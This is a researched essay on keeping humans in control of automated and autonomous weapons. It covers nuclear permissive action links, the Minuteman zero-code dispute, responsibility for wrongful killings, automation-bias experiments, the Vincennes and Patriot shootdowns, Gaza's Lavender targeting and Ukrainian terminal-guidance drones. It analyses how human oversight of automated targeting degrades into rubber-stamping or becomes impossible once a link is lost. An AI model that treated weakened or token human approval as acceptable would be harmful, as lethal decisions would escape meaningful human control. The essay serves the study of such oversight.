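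Much of the push came from civilians. Members of Congress on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints an account of the declassified documents. An official task force found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, OpEdNews adds, but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allies. President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further shipments to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records.

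In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, that set out five options. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert, and would take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every American weapon committed to NATO in Europe, including those for carrier aircraft, and would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. Nine months after his order, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the country's top priority.

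Wiesner's memorandum lists four aims for a weapon lock, each harder to achieve than the last: to stop a lone psychotic, to meet the legal requirements for American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would work well against the psychotic and deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not fully achieve the last aim unless the weapon could destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

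Many military leaders resisted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. According to *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, senior generals also resisted because they disliked Kennedy and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Similar feelings lasted for decades in the navy. An article published by the Naval Submarine League criticized people who wanted locks on Trident submarine missiles for not understanding the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers.

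Wiesner responded to the worry about readiness by saying that any level of command could hold the number. If necessary, leaders could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as before. This probably made the locks easier to accept. It also meant that a working lock might provide no control, depending on who had been told the number.

Some weapons got the locks later than others. Wiesner expected to fit them to the weapons in Europe in little more than two years. For the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in silos in the United States, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until officials had studied a feasibility report. Bombers and long-range missiles did not all have effective coded controls until about 1977, and submarines got theirs later.

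### Were the launch codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later a scholar at Princeton, wrote in 2004 that the air force had installed locks on the missiles but set the code to eight zeros, which everyone on the crews knew. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes the reaction of Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, who believed the locks were essential: "Who the hell authorized that?" In 2014, after lawmakers asked about the story, the military told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

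Blair (2015) replied with the air force's own documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 has the code switches set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code and crews only turned a switch, which suggests that the zeros were not just a peacetime setting to be replaced by the real code in wartime. The air force's official history for 1977 also describes a project to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with their orders, which means they had not needed a code from outside before then.

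Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, thinks the story confuses two devices. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) explains that a permissive action link is inside the bomb, behind a barrier against tampering, whereas the Minuteman's code panel controlled the missile's launch. This distinction is sound, so the zeros are not evidence about the locks on the bombs in Europe. Bellovin also says that the locks in the bombs were meant to deal with capture and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That claim goes too far, since Wiesner's list of aims includes preventing unauthorised use by American forces.

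On balance, Blair seems to be right about the substance. Until 1977 the Minuteman crews had a code panel but did not need a secret code. An inspector at a launch centre would have found the safety switch correctly installed, with its dials set to zero.

The air force introduced real codes in 1977 to compensate for relaxing another safeguard. According to Blair, it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and to make up for the extra shifts it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This relaxed the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons. In a staged release, people may likewise give up one safeguard only once another is working.

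### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear lock is meant to stop people from using a weapon without permission. The counter-drone gun at step five is already authorized to fire, and the danger is that it will fire at the wrong object. A lock would not prevent that, because it does not check the target.

Guns also leave less time for unlocking than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades and still be usable when the code arrives, but someone who has to enter a code before each burst of machine-gun fire will lose the base. Locks for guns therefore have to control changes of mode, such as the move from step three to step four, rather than each shot.

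Kennedy's locks also let one government keep control of weapons in other countries' hands. The United States does not usually keep such control over conventional weapons it exports. Sengupta reports in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* that the Bullfrog's maker has signed contracts with both countries' armed forces. Unless the contracts or the software prevent it, each buyer can choose how much authority to give the weapon.

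Governments have also made much stronger promises about nuclear weapons than about conventional ones. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) records statements supporting human control from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. In May 2026 the United States repeated that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for the president's decisions on nuclear use. It has never made that promise in its policy on conventional weapons. Even the nuclear promises lack agreed definitions, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to enforce them.

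### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A staged release puts a name beside each step. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in the 2007 article "Killer Robots" that if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be unfair to blame anyone whose name is there. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armies owe this even to their enemies. The argument then goes through the candidates:

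- **The programmer** may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and cannot predict what it will do after it has learned from experience.
- **The commander** ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less the order determines whom it kills.
- **The machine** cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong if none of them can fairly bear the blame. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but not enough to be fully responsible. An officer could volunteer to take the blame as a condition of using the weapon, but Sparrow considers this unfair too, because the officer would be punished for something that nobody controlled.

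Sparrow is writing about machines that make choices their makers and users cannot foresee. For simpler weapons, Sparrow accepts the ordinary view that a commander is responsible for a guided missile, just as for an artillery shell that may miss. The gun at step two is clearly one of these simpler weapons. At step five, with a fixed program, a ten-minute timer and a small block of airspace, it is still closer to the shell than to the child soldier. A weapon that kept learning while it searched a province would be much closer to the machines Sparrow describes.

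The main reply draws on command responsibility, a doctrine that appears in the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Commanders can thus already be at fault for killings they neither ordered nor chose, because they failed to supervise their forces. Marcus Schulzke, in "Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility" (2013), answers Sparrow along these lines. Armies already divide responsibility among levels of command while limiting what each level may do, and Schulzke thinks the same hierarchy can assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon to its makers and its civilian and military superiors.

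Command responsibility is hard to apply to an autonomous gun because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a gun cannot commit one because it has no intentions. Prosecutors could avoid the problem by treating the gun as a weapon and judging the commander's own decision to switch it on. An officer who sets it to step five beside a school, knowing that it confuses toy drones with armed ones, has done something wrong. The difficult case is an honest accident, in which the tests were good and the gun stayed within its limits but still killed a child who had a toy drone. Nobody has committed a crime, so command responsibility is of little use. Sparrow's defenders would call this the responsibility gap, while critics can answer that nobody has committed a crime when a well-made shell falls short either. The critics have the stronger argument as long as people could estimate the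 risk of such an accident in advance and had agreed to accept it.

Staged release makes this easier to judge, because it leaves evidence of what each person knew. If a commander kept the gun at step four after operators had missed three friendly drones in drills, investigators would have a strong argument that the commander should have known. But a signature can make a scapegoat of a captain who never saw the test results or could not have refused to sign. The signer should therefore be someone who receives the results and has the authority to refuse the step.

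### Why stepping back is harder

As the gun gains authority, there is less evidence for returning it to an earlier step. Suppose it picks a wrong target 5 times in every 1,000. At step two the operator might catch and record four of these mistakes and fire on one. At step four the supervisor has less time and might stop only two, so the gun fires on three. At step five it fires on all five, and nobody records a mistake unless someone examines the wreckage or reports a missing drone. Because recorded mistakes fall from four to two to none, an officer who reads only the record will think the gun is improving when it is actually firing on more wrong targets.

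The base may also no longer have enough operators to go back to an earlier step. Six guns at step two, with one operator each and three shifts a day, need 18 trained operators. At step four, one supervisor may watch all six guns, so three people are enough. If officers find a serious fault a year later, they need 15 more operators that night to go back to step two, and the army has probably sent them elsewhere or stopped training them. The nuclear case was similar, since the air force was trying to shrink its crews when it brought in real codes.

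Returning to a higher step also takes many trials. After one wrongful engagement in 3,000 trials, the gun would need about 1,700 further trials without one to requalify, and perhaps more if engineers changed its software to fix the fault. A commander who knows this has a reason to argue that an incident was a special case, or that the object was never properly identified as friendly. Military pressure gives the commander further reasons, especially if the base is under attack.

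Wiesner's memorandum shows that loosening a control can take one message, because leaders only had to release a number, but tightening the Minuteman controls took new panels, new checklists and a new way of sending codes. Designers can make tightening easier by keeping the lower steps in working order. The gun should still have its human trigger at step five, and crews should operate it at step two for some days each month so that going back is routine.

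An expiry date would help more. If the gun's authority lapses every 30 days, somebody has to review the record and sign again to keep it at step four. Otherwise it drops to step three. As under a consent rule, doing nothing lowers the gun's authority, so an officer who wants to step back doesn't have to win an argument first. The base would need to schedule the deadline for a quiet hour with enough operators on shift, since a gun that suddenly starts requiring approval during a raid could get people killed.

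## Keeping operators able to judge and intervene

An operator who is awake, trained and seated in front of a working button can still miss a weapon's mistake or notice it too late. Some of the causes get stronger as the weapon improves.

### Why a person at the controls may not be in control

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that come from automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when an air-defence operator fires at an airliner that the software has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when the operator does nothing about a real missile that the software has missed.

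Accurate machines encourage this bias, because an operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors from this bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

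Attention also fades when a machine does most of the work. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls. Weeks later, in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. These examples involve drivers, but a soldier who spends a night shift monitoring a machine as it scans an empty sky has a similar job.

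An operator who has stopped paying attention loses situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what is happening around the weapon, and needs time to recover it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off, so the pilots had to take over at the most difficult moment. They stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, although the computer was warning them of it amid a flurry of other alerts. Some analysts also worried that years of automated flying had weakened pilots' skills.

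Operators can also trust a machine too little. Suppose the warning software at an air base detects 1,000 birds and two hostile drones in a day, and flags both drones but also 1% of the birds. The crew gets 12 alarms, and ten are false even though the software is right about 99% of the birds. A crew that has learned that most alarms are false may be slow to react to a real drone. Engineers could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more drones. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

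### Experiments with advice from a machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. A supposed teammate, either an AI program or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. In a control condition, nobody gave an opinion.

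The researchers compared people by how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. After advice from the AI, those with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. The results fit this explanation, but they measure how much the AI influenced people rather than how often it misled them, since its advice was right half the time.

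Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

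These figures are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For the trials where it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

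The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The civilians took part three years before the cadets and knew less about AI. They identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. The model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference in results. The cadets are also students, so the result may not apply to serving operators, many of whom have spent years with one weapon.

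The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret as evidence that training does little to reduce algorithm aversion, because it seems to include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 702 civilians each saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 trials with advice, which is close to the 1,592 that the study counts.

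Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission in which participants could not check the machine's advice. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

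| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final answers were worse than chance because its members were usually right at first and then reversed most of their answers. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

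How foolish these participants were is debatable. The robot had described itself as fallible, but nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was random. Someone who assumed the robot was right 90% of the time would have been sensible to follow it. Operators in a war may be just as unable to discover bad advice, since they often do not learn whom a strike killed.

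The reversal rates are much higher than in the aircraft experiments, though the two are not directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases where the robot disagreed. Part of the difference is probably that participants in the aircraft experiments could still see the shape of a wing in the picture, while Holbrook's participants had to remember the symbol. Participants who gave in to the robot had also been less sure of their original answers. If this explanation is right, an operator who can examine the evidence will resist bad advice better than one who sees only the machine's conclusion.

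In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

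The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment measures whether advice influenced the cadets, not whether it led them into error. Every cadet received advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds if the researchers had simply asked them twice. The similar shares suggest that the cadets took a robot about as seriously as a person, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

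### What volunteers can and cannot show

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the researchers assigned advice at random, so they can be confident that it changed people's judgments. They cannot say how often a real crew would fire at the wrong aircraft. Nobody was shooting at the volunteers, and they had no commander or colleagues to consult. A real crew's error rate could be higher, because fear and exhaustion might make operators more likely to give in to the machine, or lower, because years of experience might help them recognise its familiar faults. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and want researchers to repeat it with people who do such work.

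The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time. A weapon that has passed its tests should rarely make mistakes, and its operator may wait weeks for one. A ten-minute survey cannot reproduce the boredom of that wait. The West Point experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because participants always had a prompt to reconsider. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people defer to machines than of how large a problem this is at a particular base.

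### How many weapons one person can supervise

Overload leaves operators no time to use their judgment, however good it is. Suppose each drone needs its operator for *I* seconds and can then fly alone for *N* seconds. While one drone is flying alone, the operator can attend to *N* ÷ *I* others, so the most drones one person can handle is

1 + *N* ÷ *I*

If a drone needs 10 seconds of attention (*I*) and can then manage alone for 90 (*N*), one person can supervise ten drones. This assumes that the operator always knows at once which drone needs help and what it was doing. If working that out takes another *W* seconds each time, the limit becomes 1 + *N* ÷ (*I* + *W*). With these invented figures, a *W* of 10 seconds lowers the limit from ten drones to five.

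| Seconds lost each time | Drones one operator can supervise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 |

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used simulated drones to estimate how many drones one operator could control. The predicted number fell by up to 67% when they included the time that drones spent waiting for the operator, mainly because of loss of situational awareness.

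They also examined "management by exception", which works like a veto rule. The predicted number still fell by 36%, even though this arrangement should reduce the operator's workload. This matters because armed forces may adopt a veto rule so that one person can supervise more weapons. If a company claimed ten drones per operator without accounting for these delays, the real number might be about six under management by exception, and as low as three in the worst case.

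These predictions concern keeping drones on task. Judging whether a van carries fighters or a family could take much longer, and when several targets arrive together, the time budget described earlier also limits how many an operator can judge.

### How the Aegis and Patriot systems share the work

Accidents with real weapons provide evidence about fear, noise and chains of command that experiments cannot. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot can find, track and shoot down missiles and aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita show that crews can use both systems at similar levels of automation.

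| What the software does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | Decides what each object is |
| Also labels objects as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Decides which objects to attack |
| Also picks out the threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Fires |
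| Also fires | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Can halt the engagement |

In semi-automatic engagement the system fires only if the crew consents, while in automatic engagement it fires unless the crew vetoes. The navy preferred to leave decisions to people and assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft, while the army preferred the automatic settings. Both services shot down aircraft they should not have.

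### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

People made the important decisions. Sailors identified the aircraft, and the captain gave the order to fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, while also directing the fight against the boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots tilted the deck sharply.

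The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". Then a sailor picked up a type of identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The sailor had aimed the receiver at the airfield, and since it did not follow the airliner automatically, it may have picked up another aircraft's signal. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

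The crew also sent the aircraft seven radio warnings on emergency frequencies, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilots were most likely to answer. The crew took the pilots' silence as a further sign of hostility.

In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Three others believed this too, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's sensors had recorded this correctly. An aircraft that reaches 13,000 feet in seven minutes gains an average of nearly 500 feet every 15 seconds, so anyone who compared two readings would probably have seen the mistake. A correction could have changed the captain's decision at any point until the missiles left the ship.

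Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and doubted that these errors had mattered much. He thought any unidentified aircraft that headed for the ship and ignored its warnings would have justified the same decision. Crowe was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had at first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the investigation contradicted both statements. But if he was right that the errors mattered little, the label "assumed hostile" was a more serious problem than the altitude report, because the crew would then fire unless something showed that the aircraft was not hostile.

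The Aegis crew misread correct data about a civilian airliner's height and signals. Kahn and colleagues blame too little trust in automation, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe's review does not support this. It confirms that the sensor data were accurate but adds that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, more trust in the system would not have been enough.

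Crowe recommended that engineers look into showing on the ship's large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and redesign the displays to help with rapid decisions. A senior crew member should also confirm important reports, particularly those that arrive just before firing. The review called for a more formal way of designating targets where airliners fly, and for stricter discipline on the ship's internal circuits. The defense secretary approved the findings and withdrew the one administrative censure.

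### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18 in March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In another incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which attacked the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war. This matches the count of nine Iraqi missiles in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, since adding the two aircraft makes 11 engagements, and two of 11 is 18%.

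Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, which fits the ten-second veto that Puscas describes. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. The published accounts are hard to reconcile on this point. In either mode, the crew had the power to prevent the launch.

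The crews' displays showed friendly aircraft as threats. Horowitz and Kahn trace the shootdowns partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft. The batteries also had trouble combining their own radar data with information from other sensors, according to SpaceNews. An operator who doubted a threat label therefore had few ways to check it.

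Training had made Patriot crews less likely to doubt the system. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened. Critics also said the training favoured rote drills over judgment. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system.

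This training made sense for ballistic missiles, which arrive fast and are rarely friendly, but it was dangerous for aircraft because the coalition had many in the air. A crew could reasonably keep an automatic setting for ballistic missiles and require much more evidence before firing at anything that might have a pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It called the operating protocol "largely automatic", MIT Technology Review reports, and wanted operators to play a greater role in choosing targets. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that the problem had never been robustly fixed.

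The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had already made improvements, including changes to hardware, software and operating procedures. It was also reportedly speeding up work on a system for tracking friendly forces. The board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot easily compare the faults it found with the army's changes.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. The cadets' results suggest that educated users follow bad advice less often, while the Patriot crews followed it partly because of how the army had trained them. The Vincennes crew made a fatal mistake even though the navy taught its sailors to be sceptical of their equipment. What operators practise therefore probably matters more than how long they train. Lyell and Coiera's finding about very accurate aids is a reason to include faults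 in drills, such as a friendly aircraft labelled as hostile, so that operators get used to finding them. None of these studies tested whether such drills prevent mistakes in combat.

Operators also need new training when the software changes. Boeing added flight-control software to its 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Puscas expects a similar problem with weapons that keep learning, because operators need to understand how the system behaves and their understanding will go out of date.

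The case for clearer displays comes mostly from accidents. Investigators of the Vincennes and of Air France Flight 447 both found that crews had misunderstood correct information. Crowe's proposed altitude display would plausibly help and is inexpensive. But accidents cannot show how many mistakes a better display would have prevented. A clear display can also make a wrong label more convincing, and the Patriot crews needed reliable identification at least as much as a clearer display.

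Cummings and Mitchell's simulations support giving each operator fewer weapons, although armed forces often buy autonomous weapons so that they need fewer operators. A force that wants to show that its ratio of weapons to operators is safe could test operators with the full number of weapons, several simultaneous targets and a broken radio link, and count the attacks on wrong targets that they fail to stop. A test in which the weapons mostly fly in circles would show very little about whether the ratio is safe.

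Rotating crews should help operators pay attention by keeping them rested, but none of the experiments described here tested it. Changing crews during an attack could also cause the loss of situational awareness that rotation is supposed to prevent, because an operator who has just sat down does not know which aircraft the last shift had already checked. Overlapping shifts by 10 or 15 minutes would reduce this risk but require more people.

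How well mandatory independent checks protect against automation bias depends heavily on what makes them independent. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants recorded their own answers before hearing the robot's, a commonly proposed safeguard, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they receive any advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to weapons operators.

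Having more people check a target helps only if they do not copy one another. Suppose each of four sailors has a 5% chance of misreading an aircraft's altitude. If they read it independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 160,000. If three of them repeat what they heard from the first, the chance is 1 in 20. The four people on the Vincennes who believed the airliner was descending may have been much closer to the second case.

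A useful check would therefore use a different source, such as a second radar or a call to air traffic control, and be done by someone who does not know the software's result. A crew under missile attack may not have time for this. Such a check is easier to require for attacks on buildings and vehicles, where a delay of a few minutes often matters little.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, proposed a simpler rule in April 2026. The group wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds would prevent the most mechanical approvals, but the Patriot operators had ten and the captain of the Vincennes had minutes. The exclusion would also probably cover both systems. Congress could do more by specifying what an operator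 must check before firing than by setting a minimum time.

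## How human approval has worked in recent wars

An Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each machine-recommended target in Gaza, so a five-second minimum for review would have made no difference there. That system and the main targeting software that the United States used against Iran in 2026 were decision-support systems, which could recommend targets but not fire. Some drones in Ukraine steer themselves into a target, or even pick one, after losing contact with their operators. Nobody can refuse a strike once that link is lost, whereas an officer can always refuse a recommendation, though perhaps without having looked at it closely.

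### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza described it anonymously. They said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of the territory's residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers decided how high a score made someone a target, and could add targets by lowering the threshold. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

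According to these officers, about two weeks into the war the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. After the change, one officer said, they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. The Guardian, which published the same officers' accounts, quoted one who felt like no more than "a stamp of approval" while handling dozens of targets a day.

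Checking for a man's name or voice would catch few of the errors that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, or people who had been given a militant's old phone, and most of them would have passed this check. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. This figure estimates how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were killed by mistake, because a mark did not always lead to a strike.

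People also made the decisions after Lavender marked a target. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the officers chose a bomb and estimated how many civilians it would kill. In the early weeks, the officers said, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. Commanders, not software, set those limits, which may have led to more civilian deaths than Lavender's mistakes did, since a bomb dropped on the home of a correctly identified man can still kill his family.

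The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The denial about AI is hard to accept as it stands. The Guardian found a video of a 2023 conference at Tel Aviv University, where an Israeli intelligence colonel described software that finds unknown members of an armed group from their similarity to known ones. The colonel said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021, but insisted that people make the decisions. The statement about analysts is harder to test because it covers what they must do, not how long they took. An officer under orders to examine every target could easily have spent only 20 seconds on each.

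The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account, and other teams may have been more careful. But the officers were admitting to conduct that could get them into trouble, which is a reason to take them seriously. The military could settle the matter by publishing how long its analysts spent on each name.

### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

The radio link between a Ukrainian pilot and an explosive drone is weakest just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees and comes within range of any jammer on the target. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have responded partly by using fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable behind them. Jammers can't block the signal in the cable, and the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

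The alternative is software known as terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software stores its appearance and steers the drone to keep it in the centre of the picture, even if the link fails. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That gain is reason enough for an army to want the software, but the hit rate does not measure whether the targets were lawful.

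With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to abort the attack. If the link fails one kilometre from the target and the drone flies at an assumed 25 metres per second, nobody can stop the attack during the last 40 seconds.

The drones that Horowitz described to Schneider carry a stored library of permitted targets. If such a drone is allowed to look for any match after losing its link, it chooses the target itself. Both kinds of drone could have the same camera and computer, so someone examining the wreckage might not be able to tell which kind it was.

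The table lists these drones alongside two other Ukrainian systems described in *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article written after the Iran war began.

| System | What the machine does | What people decide | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers | Finds enemy equipment in video from drones and other cameras | Whether each target is valid, and whether to spend a munition on it | Decision support |
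| Drone with terminal guidance | Steers to a marked object after the link fails | Which object to attack, before the link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone with a target library | Searches for a match and attacks it | Which types of target to permit, and where | Autonomous, unless a person chose a specific group |
| Octopus interceptor | Detects and destroys incoming drones | The rules for engagement, set beforehand | Operator-supervised autonomous |

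Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or about one every 50 seconds. Ukrainian officials say that it filters information for people and does not replace their judgment. An article in The Cipher Brief questions whether tired analysts can validate so many targets. The volume alone does not make this impossible, because at five minutes each, 12,000 targets would take 1,000 hours to review, which is a week's work for 25 people. Ukraine could probably find that many analysts, though difficult targets would take far longer and targets do not arrive evenly through the week. Whether people approve the results without properly checking them depends on how many reviewers commanders assign, and the article gives no figures for staffing, review times or rejected targets.

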